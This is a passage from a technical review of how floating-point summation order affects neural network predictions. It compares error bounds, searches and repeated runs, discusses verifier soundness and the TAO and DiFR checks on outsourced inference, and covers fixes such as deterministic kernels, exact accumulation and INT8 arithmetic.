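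Their plots use λ = 1, for which the formula 1 − 2exp(−λ²/2) is negative, so the plotted limits carry no guarantee. The bound must hold at once for all of the roughly 897,000 weights in their fully connected network. Guaranteeing this with 99 per cent probability requires a λ of about 6.2, which makes the plotted limits for the dot products about six times larger. For 784 inputs, the larger limit is still 4.5 times smaller than the one that holds with certainty. The errors they measured in ten tests per setting are evidence that the model describes typical runs, but they don't guarantee a bound.

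### When no order can change the class

An error bound on the logits can prove that a prediction is safe. Suppose that, for every order, the computed logit of the leading class a is within E_a of its exact value, and the logit of a rival b is within E_b. By the flip condition, no order can put b ahead if

exact margin > E_a + E_b.

The condition has to hold for every competing logit, because a lower logit may have a larger error bound. If the margin comes from an ordinary run, it may be too large by E_a + E_b, so the observed margin has to exceed twice that sum.

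For example, suppose each logit is a dot product of 1,000 terms in FP32 whose absolute products add up to 100, and the inputs to the last layer are exact. Each logit is then within 0.006 of its exact value. An exact margin above 0.012 is safe, as is an observed margin above 0.024. Running the network once in FP64 gives the margin almost exactly, so a tester then needs to observe a margin of just over 0.012 instead of 0.024.

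Murray proves a stronger version that also covers small changes to the input. Let ε be the largest change allowed, measured as the length of the difference between the two inputs. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much the exact margin can change per unit of distance. Murray's theorem states that the computed class stays the same for every allowed input if, for every rival class,

observed margin > Lε + E_centre + E_ball.

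E_centre bounds the rounding error in the observed margin, and E_ball bounds the rounding error in the margin for every input within ε. When ε = 0, the two bounds are equal and the condition becomes the rule for an observed margin.

Murray directly bounds the error in the margin between two logits, which is tighter than adding a separate bound for each. An error in the last hidden vector affects both logits, so its effect on the margin depends on the difference between their weight vectors. However, the two final dot products are rounded separately, and their rounding errors may add up.

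The theorem's dot-product bound holds for every order, and Murray writes that it therefore covers any implementation of a dot product. He checked his proofs with a proof assistant, but only for sums that add terms one at a time from left to right. The extension to other orders relies on the standard argument based on counting roundings. The theorem assumes that the program rounds each operation to nearest, so it doesn't cover Winograd convolution or matrix units that cut off digits. Networks with smooth activation functions or residual connections, including most language models, would need additional error terms.

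Murray tested the certificate with FP32 networks on six datasets. Besides the image sets, these include EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and HIGGS (particle physics measurements). The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each check certified.

| Dataset | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with FP64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
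| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The loss depends on how much of the margin the certificate must reserve for rounding. On the 62-class EMNIST network, this amount averages 8 per cent of the amount reserved for changes to the input. On CIFAR-10 it averages 109 per cent, although the two networks have the same hidden layers. Murray attributes the difference to the task. CIFAR-10 images have longer input vectors, which raises the rounding bound, and the test allowed smaller changes to them. On HIGGS, the loss also rose with width, from 0.42 percentage points with hidden layers of 128 units to 5.93 with 1,024.

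Murray didn't report results for ε = 0, the case that isolates rounding. The averages suggest that the certificate would cover nearly every EMNIST image at ε = 0. On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding is about as large as the allowance for input changes, so the certificate might still cover fewer than half the images. The basic bound couldn't rule out that a different summation order would change the predictions for the rest, but that doesn't mean it would change them.

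FP64 measurements recover much of the tightness the bound has lost. A single FP64 run gives the actual lengths of the vectors inside the network, which the bound can use instead of the limits that grow at each layer. It also shows how large the rounding error was in the observed run. The certificate still covers other orders, because E_ball remains a worst-case limit and the measured lengths are those of the exact calculation, which does not depend on summation order.

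Including rounding removed no certificates in FP64, but the method certified nothing in FP16. Murray's FP16 analysis assumes that the network also adds in FP16, and he leaves kernels that add FP16 products in FP32 to future work.

### Proofs about real numbers

Many programs for verifying neural networks treat all numbers as exact and prove that the exact margin stays above zero for every input in some region. But the deployed program rounds, so the margin has to stay above the error bound. For the simple classifier with the terms 1000, 4, 4 and −1000, a proof over real numbers correctly establishes that the sum is 8 and the answer is "yes", yet six of the 15 trees give "no".

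Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated this with trained image classifiers. They dimmed an image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified region for a second image that the real program classified differently. The five convolution implementations they considered, on CPUs and GPUs, usually had different rounding errors, so each needed its own search. The verifier's own calculations also used floating-point arithmetic, which is a separate source of false proofs.

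A cautious verifier can also issue false certificates. A Lipschitz constant usually overstates how much the margin can change, but this slack doesn't always absorb the rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier that makes no rounding errors of its own and found false certificates for all three FP32 networks he tried, though they involved input changes of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes of ε, his search found no false certificates for ordinary test images. Those certificates were probably right because the rounding errors happened to be small, which the certifier never checked. Murray also cites Szász and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the verifiers they tested were unsound for the arithmetic of deployed networks.

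A verifier can become much less useful when it accounts for rounding. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, which tracks ranges of possible values through the network. GPUPoly's own FP32 analysis verified almost nothing on four of five image networks. It adds a rounding allowance to each product, and these allowances accumulate with the network's width and depth.

Another approach is to verify the program itself, including its order of addition. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain that the common exchange formats for networks omit too many implementation details for this, so they wrote their test networks as C programs. Even a single activation function can behave differently in code than in exact arithmetic. For example, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic, but in FP32 it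 gives 0.9375 at 15 and 0.93749994 at 15.0000029.

Eight general-purpose software verifiers, tested on 912 examples ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, gave the correct verdict in 11 per cent of cases on average and an incorrect one in 3 per cent. Most attempts therefore produced no verdict. The tools performed poorly on anything larger than a single layer.

A proof of this kind can be exact where an error bound is loose, because it follows the rounding of each operation. But it applies only to the summation order written in the program. If a compiler or library regroups a sum, the proof no longer covers the deployed network, but a bound based on counting roundings still does.

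## How sampled, searched and proved estimates compare

For one network, input and machine, let R be the largest error that any reachable order can produce, and let A be the largest error over all possible orders. Let S be the largest error in a set of real runs, and B a proved error bound. Then

S ≤ R ≤ A ≤ B.

The sampled estimate S can't exceed R, because every real run uses a reachable order, but it can be too low. The error bound B may overestimate the worst case, but it is never too low if its assumptions hold. A searched estimate can't exceed A, because some order produces that error. It can be below R if the search missed the worst reachable order, or above R if the machine can't produce the order that the search found. A search that only changes the load on a real GPU uses reachable orders, so its result can't exceed R.

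These inequalities compare distances from the exact result. Repeated runs give only the differences between results, which can reach 2R if the errors in two runs have opposite signs. Running the network once in higher precision gives a reference close enough to the exact result to measure S.

The inequalities also hold only if nothing but the summation order varies between runs and the arithmetic meets the bound's assumptions.

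### Three estimates of one small sum

When summing 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 in three-digit decimal arithmetic, the largest error is 8, and two of the 15 possible summation trees produce it. Ten trees drawn at random miss both with probability (13/15)¹⁰, or 24 per cent. It takes 21 draws to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The error bound is about 30, nearly four times the true worst case.

The table shows the three estimates for the two programs described earlier. One program adds the terms in order of arrival, and the other always computes (1000 + 4) + (4 − 1000). All 12 arrival orders are assumed to be equally likely. The bounds use the height of each program's tree, following Hallman and Ipsen.

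| | Order of arrival | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| True worst error for this program | 8 | 4 |
| Largest error in ten runs | 8 in 84% of trials, otherwise usually 4 | 4 |
| Search over all 15 trees | 8 | 8 |
| Error bound | 30.6 | 20.3 |

For the fixed program, the search doubles the true worst case because it includes trees that the program never uses.

Suppose the classifier answers "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold t. If t is at least 0 but below 8, the correct answer is "yes" and at least one order gives "no". If t is below −22.6, the bound of 30.6 proves that every order gives "yes". If t is between −22.6 and 0, every order gives "yes" and a search finds no flip, but the bound is too loose to prove that none exists. In a real network with too many orders to enumerate, a tester can't tell whether a prediction in this gap is safe or the search missed an order that flips it.

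### What worst-case accuracy means

A search can also estimate worst-case accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct under every summation order. The tester counts a prediction as correct only if the search finds no order that makes it wrong. The result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, which may be lower if the search missed orders that cause more errors.

A guarantee needs a lower limit, which comes from certificates. The number of correct predictions that hold under every order lies between these limits:

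certified and correct ≤ correct under every order ≤ correct after the search.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues describe their learned permutations as "a tight upper bound on robustness". The accuracy under these permutations is an upper bound on robustness over all orders, but they give no certificates to show that it is tight. Their background-load search gave similar accuracy, which is some evidence that neither search missed much, although both could have missed the same orders. Robustness over reachable orders may also be higher than the accuracy under the learned permutations.

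The figure also combines the results of many searches and doesn't describe any single run. The researchers searched for a permutation separately for each input, and the 402 nodes that stayed correct in the unaltered GraphSAGE test are those for which the search found no permutation that caused an error. A single run uses one set of orders and may never get all the vulnerable nodes wrong at once.

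### Bounds for one operator at a time

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses both proved bounds and measured tolerances on the same networks, so the two can be compared directly. TAO is a system for checking whether an outside provider ran a public model honestly. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the input and output, and anyone can rerun the model and dispute the result. Honest providers' machines may add numbers in different orders, so the check has to allow for small differences.

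If someone objects, TAO divides the network's operators (single steps, such as matrix multiplications) into parts. The challenger finds the first part whose output differs by too much, and TAO divides that part again, repeating until one operator remains. With two parts per round, this took 11 to 13 rounds on the networks tested. Both sides have then agreed on the remaining operator's inputs, so the tolerance needs to cover only that operator's rounding. This avoids carrying an error bound through the whole network, where it can grow at every layer.

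To find an operator's bound, TAO follows its elementary steps. If a step computes f from inputs x_i that already have errors of at most ε_i, its own error is at most about

Σ |∂f/∂x_i| ε_i + u|f|.

The first part is the inherited error, and the second is the new rounding error. For sums, TAO can use either the classical bound, which holds with certainty, or a probabilistic bound with λ = 4, which is about 16 times smaller for a sum of 4,096 terms.

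The softmax operator, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, shows why such bounds can be loose. It first subtracts the highest score m from each score x. TAO allows an error of u(|x| + |m|) for this step, although the standard model gives only u|x − m|. For scores of 29 and 30 in FP32, TAO allows 59u, or 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, while the actual subtraction gives exactly −1. Exponentiating the result turns the allowance into a relative error of the same size and adds 2u for the exponential function itself. TAO then adds further allowances for summing the exponentials and dividing by their total.

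Yao and colleagues call their theoretical bounds sound, but the probabilistic version they chose for practical use can fail. Its chance of failure is at most 0.07 per cent for a single sum. For an output of 4,096 numbers, these limits add up to more than 100 per cent, so they give no guarantee for the whole output.

TAO also compares the provider's result with a second computed result and allows them to differ by one error bound. Each result can be off by up to the bound, in opposite directions, so a rigorous test would allow twice the bound. This is unlikely to matter in practice, because actual errors in the tested transformer models are far below the bounds.

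### Tolerances from four types of GPU

To set the measured tolerances, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator, they compared the outputs of each pair of GPUs number by number and recorded the size of the differences at various percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. They then took the largest value at each percentile over all inputs and pairs, and multiplied it by 3.

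An operator's output must fit the whole profile. For example, if the largest median difference was 2 × 10⁻⁷, at most half the numbers in a later output may differ by more than 6 × 10⁻⁷. A provider therefore can't make every number as wrong as the worst one in the sample.

The calibration covers many inputs but very few summation orders. Yao and colleagues used deterministic settings, under which each GPU should repeat its order for a given operator and input shape. Fifty inputs of the same shape then change the numbers being added but not the order, so four GPU types give at most four orders. The stability figures in their main results cover the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles, so they don't show whether the largest differences had settled.

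None of the 1,000 honest inputs tested per model caused a dispute, even without the factor of 3. By the earlier rule, this limits the rate of false disputes to about 0.3 per cent for similar inputs on the same GPUs. A dispute begins only when the final output is outside its tolerance, so the test doesn't show that every operator stayed within its own tolerance. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new devices, kernels or libraries may produce honest results outside the tolerances, which would need updating.

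*DiFR* shows that adding machines to the sample makes a check less likely to reject an honest machine but more likely to miss a real mistake. Its method flags a provider whose chosen tokens differ too much from those of a trusted run. For the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B, combining honest runs from A100 and H200 GPUs widened the range of acceptable differences, which made it hard to detect a provider that used a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Detection was strong when the provider and the verifier used the same H200 set-up.

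### Measured differences and bounds

Yao and colleagues compared the measured differences with the theoretical bounds for an image classifier (ResNet-152), a text classifier (BERT-large) and a language model (Qwen3-8B), all in FP32.

| Model | Most measured differences | Most theoretical bounds |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 10⁻⁶ or less | about 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-8B | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| ResNet-152 | about 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁵, with some much larger |

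They put the gap at 100 to 1,000 times for the two transformers. The bounds may be even looser than this suggests, because each GPU appears to have run the whole model. The measured differences would then include errors inherited from earlier operators, while each bound covers only one operator's own rounding. The gap nearly disappears for ResNet-152. The paper doesn't discuss this, but inherited errors may help explain it.

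We can't tell from a large gap between the measured errors and the error bound how much larger the worst order's error is than the measured ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 products that cancel, the formulas of Brower and colleagues give an average order a typical error about 4,000 times smaller than the bound. A very bad order's error is about 22 times larger than an average one's, and the remaining factor of about 190 comes from the looseness of the bound.

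Even bounds designed for typical errors are somewhat loose. In the experiments in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), the probabilistic bounds were about ten times the actual error, although they correctly predicted how fast the error grows with the number of terms.

### Perturbations inside the tolerances

Yao and colleagues then tested whether a dishonest provider could change the answer while staying within the tolerances. They added small perturbations to the operators' outputs and used gradient steps to push a chosen wrong class above the leading one. After each step, they reduced any perturbation that was too large. For each input, they sorted the wrong classes by how far they trailed the leader, split them into five equal groups, and picked one target at random from each.

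The table shows the success rate for the group closest to the leader, based on 500 attempts per model for each theoretical bound and 250 for the measured tolerances.

| Model | Deterministic bounds | Probabilistic bounds | Measured tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The success rate was also 0 per cent with the measured tolerances multiplied by 2 or 3. In their introduction, Yao and colleagues give 2.4 per cent as the highest success rate under theoretical bounds, but this figure applies only to the probabilistic bounds. With bounds that hold for certain, the rate for BERT-large is more than 20 times higher.

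These figures don't measure how often summation order changes an answer, because the perturbations need not correspond to any order. In the four-term example, the bound of 30.6 lets an attack choose any total from −22.6 to 38.6, but the 15 trees produce only 0, 4, 8 and 10. The attack can also choose a separate value for each number in an operator's output and coordinate these choices across the whole network, which a change of order does not allow.

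The size of the effect supports this. For Qwen3-8B, failed attacks within the unmultiplied tolerances still reduced the gap between two logits by 0.77 on average. Cooper and colleagues measured a typical FP32 shift between GPUs of 0.00002 to 0.00004 in other language models, so the attack moved the logits roughly 20,000 times further than an ordinary change of GPU. Coordinated errors clearly compound, although Yao and colleagues write that the permitted errors "do not naturally compound", which may be true of errors that arise without an attack.

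Measured tolerances used this way can make the worst-case estimate too low or too high. Each operator's tolerance comes from a sample, so it can be too small, while pushing all operators to their limits at once can greatly exaggerate the error in the final output.

The zeros in the last column also offer limited reassurance, because the targets were random tokens from the closest fifth of the vocabulary, not the runner-up. In Qwen3-8B, that fifth contains about 30,000 tokens. The published averages imply that a typical target trailed the top token by about 18 logits, so a shift of 0.77 had little chance of success. If Qwen3-8B has margins like those Cooper and colleagues measured, the runner-up trails by less than 0.77 at roughly 5 to 13 per cent of positions. With the factor of 3 that TAO uses, the average shift was 2.05, which would put more positions at risk. Repeating the attack with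 the runner-up as the target would test this.

For ResNet-152, the measured tolerances were less strict than the probabilistic bounds. With the factor of 3, they let the attack reduce the gap by 0.94 on average, compared with 0.50 for the probabilistic bounds. The advantage of measured tolerances in this study therefore applies to the transformers but not to ResNet-152.

Yao and colleagues suggest handling near-ties with a rule fixed in advance, such as picking the token that comes first in a set order. The rule would still need a cut-off for what counts as a near-tie, and two honest machines could compute gaps on opposite sides of it. With a cut-off of 0.1, for instance, one might compute 0.09999 and the other 0.10001.

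### Using a bound to check a published number

A correct measurement can't exceed a valid bound, so a bound can expose mistakes in an experiment or its description. The results of Thinking Machines' shuffles of eight FP64 numbers pass this check. The numbers' absolute values add up to 2.02, so no order can produce an error above 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the largest total in the shuffles was about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷.

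If its inputs have a variance of 1, the linear classifier that Shanmugavelu and colleagues tested near its decision boundary has outputs that vary more than the bound of about 10⁻¹³ allows. As calculated earlier, the range for the constructed orders is then about 30,000 times too wide. The range for real runs is also about 10,000 times too wide, so the mismatch remains even if the GPU can't reach the constructed orders.

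Larger inputs could explain a range of ±3 × 10⁻⁹, since the bound grows in proportion to them. Even with the worst possible rounding at every step, the inputs would need a standard deviation of at least about 30,000. For inputs with a variance of 1, Brower and colleagues' formula for an average order gives the error a standard deviation of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The inputs would have to be tens of millions of times larger to make that range likely, which would be an odd choice for a test of this kind.

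Lower precision is another possible cause, but a calculation entirely in FP32 doesn't fit well either. With a variance of 1, the error in an average summation order would have a standard deviation of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is wider than the reported range. A mislabelled axis in one plot is also unlikely, because the distance at which flips stopped agrees with the range of the dot product.

The paper doesn't state the variance, and the mismatch remains unresolved. Checking the published code for the inputs' standard deviation and number format would probably settle it. Another test is to repeat the experiment in FP32. FP32's unit roundoff is about 540 million times larger than FP64's, so the range should widen by roughly that factor if the original experiment used FP64 throughout, and change much less if an FP32 step already determined the range.

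Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. If the experiment had used FP32, the bound would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a range 10,000 times wider than the reported one would still have passed.

### Choosing a method

The three methods work best in combination. A tester can first compute an error bound and set aside every prediction whose margin exceeds it, then search the rest for flips. If the search finds a flip with a constructed order, the tester still has to establish whether the machine can use that order, for example by recovering the kernel's addition tree. The tester can then use repeated runs to estimate how often the flip occurs in service.

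Testing the search on short sums also helps. A sum of ten terms has about 34 million possible trees, few enough for a computer to try them all, so a tester can count how often the search finds the true worst case. A search that often fails on ten terms is unlikely to succeed on 1,000.

| Method | Cost | Orders covered | Direction of error | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs on one machine | About 3/p runs without a flip to rule out a flip rate above p | Those that occur during the test | Too low | How often does this machine change its answer? |
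| Runs on many machines | Access to every type of machine, with separate runs for each setting | Those used by the sampled machines | Too low for the full range of machines | Do these machines agree? |
| Search over constructed orders | Often 1,000 or more runs per input | Those tried, whether reachable or not | Too low over all orders; either way for one machine | Is there an order that changes this prediction? |
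| Search using a background load | Up to 100,000 runs per input | Reachable orders under the loads tried | Too low | Can another job on this GPU change the answer? |
| Deterministic error bound | About one run, plus the calculation of the bound | All | Too high | Is this prediction safe under every order? |
| Probabilistic error bound | Similar to a deterministic bound | Typical orders, if the error model holds | Usually too high, but can be too low | How large is the error likely to be? |
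| Measured tolerance for each operator | In TAO, 50 inputs on each of four GPU types | Those sampled, plus combinations that no order may produce | Either way | Is this result consistent with an honest run? |

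## Fixing the order or making the sum exact

Developers can remove some or all of the variation instead of estimating it. Most remedies limit the orders in which the numbers can be added, ideally to one. Higher precision doesn't limit the order, but it makes the rounding errors smaller. Exact arithmetic doesn't limit the order either, but it gives the same total for every order.

### A fixed order for merging

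A split-K kernel with atomic merging adds its partial sums in whatever order they arrive. Balusamy and Mohan wrote a version that keeps the eight-way split but always merges in the same order. Each block writes its partial sum to its own place in memory, then adds one to a shared counter. The last block to do so adds all eight partial sums in block order. The blocks still update the counter atomically, but the counter is an integer, so the order of the updates doesn't affect its final value. This design reduces the number of reachable trees for merging eight partial sums from 20,160 to one.

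A test of the effect on generated text ran three models ten times on 50 mathematics problems and 50 programming problems, and compared the later runs with the first. With atomic merging, the text differed in 17.3 per cent of the mathematics comparisons and 15.0 per cent of the programming ones. With the fixed merge, it never differed. The fixed merge increased latency by 1.69 per cent on average. An unsplit kernel also sums in just one order, but the fixed merge was 19.2 per cent faster.

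This remedy removes run-to-run variation from one operation. Outputs still changed with the batch size, probably because the summation order in other kernels depends on matrix shape.

### One order for every batch size and number of GPUs

Thinking Machines released batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and RMSNorm in September 2025. They used the kernels to run the language model Qwen3-8B deterministically in vLLM, according to Willison's (2025) blog summary of their post. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another serving program, adopted the same approach.

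Zhang and colleagues explain that these kernels process each row of the batch independently. In RMSNorm, one processor core adds up a whole row. In matrix multiplication, one core computes each dot product from start to finish, without split-K. Adding rows to the batch therefore doesn't change the summation tree for any existing row.

The number of GPUs can still change the tree. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed kernels that use one binary tree both within and between GPUs. Suppose a dot product has eight equal parts, with partial sums p₁ to p₈. The tree is always

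((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈)).

One GPU computes the whole sum of eight numbers. Two GPUs compute one half each and then add the two results, while four GPUs add one pair each and then add the four results in pairs. All three setups perform the same additions.

In tests with 12 combinations of batch size and GPU count, the ordinary BF16 version of Qwen3-8B produced an average of 12 different texts per AIME'24 problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced this to 7.87, and adding the tree kernels reduced it to one.

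Batch-invariant kernels gave the same text at all three batch sizes on one GPU, and also on two, but not on four or eight. If all the remaining combinations differ, there are 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8 texts, which explains the middle figure. Two GPUs have only two partial sums to merge, so only one tree is possible. With four or more, the communication library can use several, and Rhyner and colleagues list message size, which grows with the batch, as one of the factors that determine which it uses.

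| Kernels | Changes that no longer affect the order | Reported increase in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed split-K merge (Balusamy and Mohan) | Repeated runs | 1.0–2.6% |
| Batch-invariant, from Thinking Machines (listed by Rhyner and colleagues) | Batch size | 60–110% |
| Batch-invariant, in SGLang (Zhang and colleagues) | Batch size | 10–33% |
| Batch-invariant and tree-based (Zhang and colleagues) | Batch size and number of GPUs | 22–63% |

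The slowdown from batch invariance depends heavily on the implementation. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20 per cent for Thinking Machines' matrix multiplication alone, while Cankaya notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, claims minimal overhead for its own batch-invariant kernels. Zhang and colleagues' matrix kernel, which they describe as unoptimised, reached 63 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS in BF16.

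### Higher precision

LayerCast, the method from Yuan and colleagues that stores weights in BF16 and calculates in FP32, reduces the differences between summation orders without fixing the order, so flips become rarer but remain possible. The proved error bound also shrinks in proportion to u.

Cooper and colleagues tested how much the summation order can still vary by giving an A100, an L40S and an H100 identical inputs for seven matrix multiplications. With LayerCast, no multiplication gave the same bits on all three GPUs, and the largest differences were between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ times the size of the output.

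LayerCast also generates text slowly, because it expands every weight matrix to FP32 in memory before using it, so the GPU must read twice as many bytes as in BF16. Cooper and colleagues' own method, ReproFuse, expands the weights inside the processor instead and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast.

ReproFuse also fixes the order. It uses ordinary fused multiply-add instructions, which follow the IEEE standard, instead of the matrix units, whose internal arithmetic differs between GPU generations. Its settings depend only on the shape of the matrices. The usual alternative is to time several settings on each GPU and keep the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues did this on three GPUs, the same settings were fastest on all three for only three of nine shapes.

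With ReproFuse, all seven multiplications were bit-identical across the three GPUs. In complete models, the margins on the A100 and L40S were identical at 98.4 per cent of positions, compared with 4.0 per cent under LayerCast. The H100's margins matched those of either other GPU at only 9.6 per cent of positions, because ReproFuse leaves attention and normalisation to kernels that vary with the GPU.

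Modern NVIDIA GPUs typically round inputs to TF32 before multiplying matrices, even when the settings specify FP32. PyTorch has a switch to prevent this, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it doesn't affect kernels written in Triton, a widely used language for GPU programs.

### A repeatable order can be a bad one

Suppose one manufacturer always adds the four terms from the first section as ((1000 + 4) + 4′) − 1000, and another always uses ((4 + 4′) + 1000) − 1000. The first gets 0 and the second gets 10. Both results are repeatable, but the exact sum is 8. The first manufacturer's order has the largest error of all 15 trees, and no two trees give results further apart than these.

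A fixed order makes the worst case for one machine easy to measure. The machine can use only that order, so comparing a single run with one in much higher precision gives the error for that input. The measurement has to be repeated for other inputs, and it doesn't apply to a machine with a different fixed order.

Balusamy and Mohan asked a language model whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic, using the unsplit kernel and the fixed eight-way merge. Each method's answers were the same in every run. The unsplit kernel was 94.2 per cent accurate and the fixed merge was 94.3 per cent accurate, so the two summation orders must have produced different answers for at least one comment.

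With atomic merging, two comments changed class between runs. Both started with a probability of exactly 0.5, which counts as toxic, and fell to 0.46879. The difference between the two logits changed by 0.125, which is the spacing between BF16 values from 16 to 32. Fixing the order gives such a comment the same label on every run, but the label is no better justified.

Rhyner and colleagues found larger disagreements between manufacturers. They trained a language model with AMD's and NVIDIA's own four-bit matrix kernels. Training losses were identical on one GPU and four GPUs from the same manufacturer, but differed between manufacturers from the first step, when the weights were still the same. The set-ups also used different attention kernels, so matrix multiplication may not be the only cause. Using the same summation order alone wouldn't remove the difference, because the manufacturers'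 matrix units round intermediate results differently.

A designer can at least choose an order with a small error bound. The earlier sum in eight blocks has one because its summation tree is much shorter than the tree for adding terms one at a time.

### Sums that never round

Order matters only because the computer rounds between additions. With four decimal digits instead of three, the sum of 1000, 4, 4 and −1000 never needs rounding, since no partial sum is larger than 1008, so all 15 trees give 8. An exact accumulator applies this idea in binary. It has enough digits for every partial sum and rounds only the final total, so every order gives the same result, the representable number closest to the true sum.

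The accumulator has to hold the partial sums as well as the total, and a wider format doesn't guarantee that it can. FP64 still loses the 0.1 in (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰. An accumulator wide enough for any input can be slow. Rhyner and colleagues cite an earlier exact method that took up to 16 times as long as ordinary matrix multiplication.

Their own system, CertiSum, avoids most of this cost by checking whether ordinary FP32 addition happens to be exact already. They built it for training language models in MXFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits and gives every block of 32 numbers a shared scale, which is a power of two. All the products in a dot product are therefore whole-number multiples of one small unit. Let aₖ and bₖ be the inputs as whole numbers, and let

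T = |a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … + |aₙbₙ|.

No partial sum in any order can be larger than T. FP32 has 24 significant bits, so it stores every whole number below 2²⁴ exactly. If T is below 2²⁴ and the unit is neither too large nor too small for the format, no addition rounds, so the order can't change the result.

The same check works in three-digit decimal arithmetic, where the limit is 1000. For 400, 4, 4 and −400, T is 808, so all 15 trees must give exactly 8. For 1000, 4, 4 and −1000, T is 2008 and the check fails. A failed check doesn't prove that a particular order rounds, since eight of the 15 trees are still exact.

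Calculating T for every output would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead records three numbers for each row of inputs: the sum of the absolute values (L), the largest absolute value (M) and the sum of the squares (Q). Then

T ≤ min(LₐM_b, MₐL_b, √(QₐQ_b)).

For a = (3, −1, 2) and b = (4, 4, −1), T is 18 and the three limits are 24, 27 and about 21.5. If the smallest limit is too high, CertiSum tries tighter ones, and if those are also too high, it recomputes the output exactly. GPUs that split a sum between them must also exchange exact partial sums. In three-digit arithmetic, rounding 1004 to 1000 before adding −1000 from another GPU would lose the 4 again.

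On a set of educational web pages, 24 bits were enough for 99.2 per cent of the matrix outputs. CertiSum still sends attention directly to slower exact kernels, along with most of the calculations that update the weights. Training steps took 11.8 to 60.5 per cent longer than in a similar system without exact sums, and up to 77.3 per cent longer with small inputs. 200 training steps gave identical bits on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

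Rhyner and colleagues also tested inference with 32 general-knowledge questions. They ran each question alone on one GPU, then in a batch of four, and counted how many answers stayed the same.

| Method | Unchanged on one GPU | Unchanged on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CertiSum | 32 | 32 |
| Similar four-bit system without exact sums | 31 | 0 |
| BF16 in deterministic mode | 29 | 25 |

All three methods gave the same answers when repeated under the same conditions, so the losses in the last two rows come from changing the batch size or the number of GPUs. The researchers didn't report inference speed, so the training figures are the only guide to how much the methods slow a model down.

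The sums are exact only for the inputs after rounding to four bits, so CertiSum doesn't recover the accuracy lost in that rounding. The guarantee also assumes that the matrix units keep at least 24 bits when they line up several products, which needs checking on each type of chip. Functions such as exponentials are not sums, so Rhyner and colleagues had to make these functions agree separately, partly by using the same lookup tables on both manufacturers' GPUs.

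### Integer arithmetic

Many phones and small devices run networks with eight-bit integers (INT8) instead of floating-point numbers. Adding and multiplying integers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't affect the sum as long as the total doesn't overflow.

When the total doesn't fit, the result depends on the hardware. Suppose a program adds 900, 200 and −300 and can store nothing above 999. If the hardware saturates, replacing any larger total with 999, the order matters again, because (900 + 200) − 300 gives 699 while 900 + (200 − 300) gives 800. If the total instead wraps around like a car's odometer, 1100 becomes 100, and subtracting 300 wraps it back to 800. Wrapping gives the same result in every order, but that result is wrong if the final total is out of range.

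Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested INT8 networks on Raspberry Pi boards. The INT8 version of their small classifier gave bit-identical outputs with both sets of kernels and on all four boards, unlike the FP32 version. Two larger image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave identical outputs for 500 images on two processor designs. The timings suggest that the two designs used different instructions for the sums, but they didn't confirm this by profiling the processors.

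In the software used for the larger networks, no product exceeds 16,256, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of at least 131,072 products, far more than these networks add at once. Some x86 processors instead add pairs of products in 16 bits and cap each sum at 32,767. For example, 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 is 36,900, but the processor returns 32,767. Kernels that pair the products differently can therefore get different totals. Newer Intel instructions avoid this by adding directly in 32 bits.

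Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra use saturation to explain why the survey of 75 platforms by Schlögl and colleagues found differences that their own study did not. Saturation can't explain the survey's differences, because its networks used FP32. It could make INT8 results vary on older Intel-type processors, but the Raspberry Pi study didn't test any.

Converting a network to INT8 also changes some of its predictions. The predicted class changed for 27 of 1,000 images with the small network, and it differed from the FP32 class for 8.0 per cent of images with MobileNetV2 and 6.8 per cent with ResNet50V2. These changes were the same on both processors, so a developer can measure them once before release. INT8 was also faster than FP32, by a factor of five for ResNet50V2 on the newer processor.

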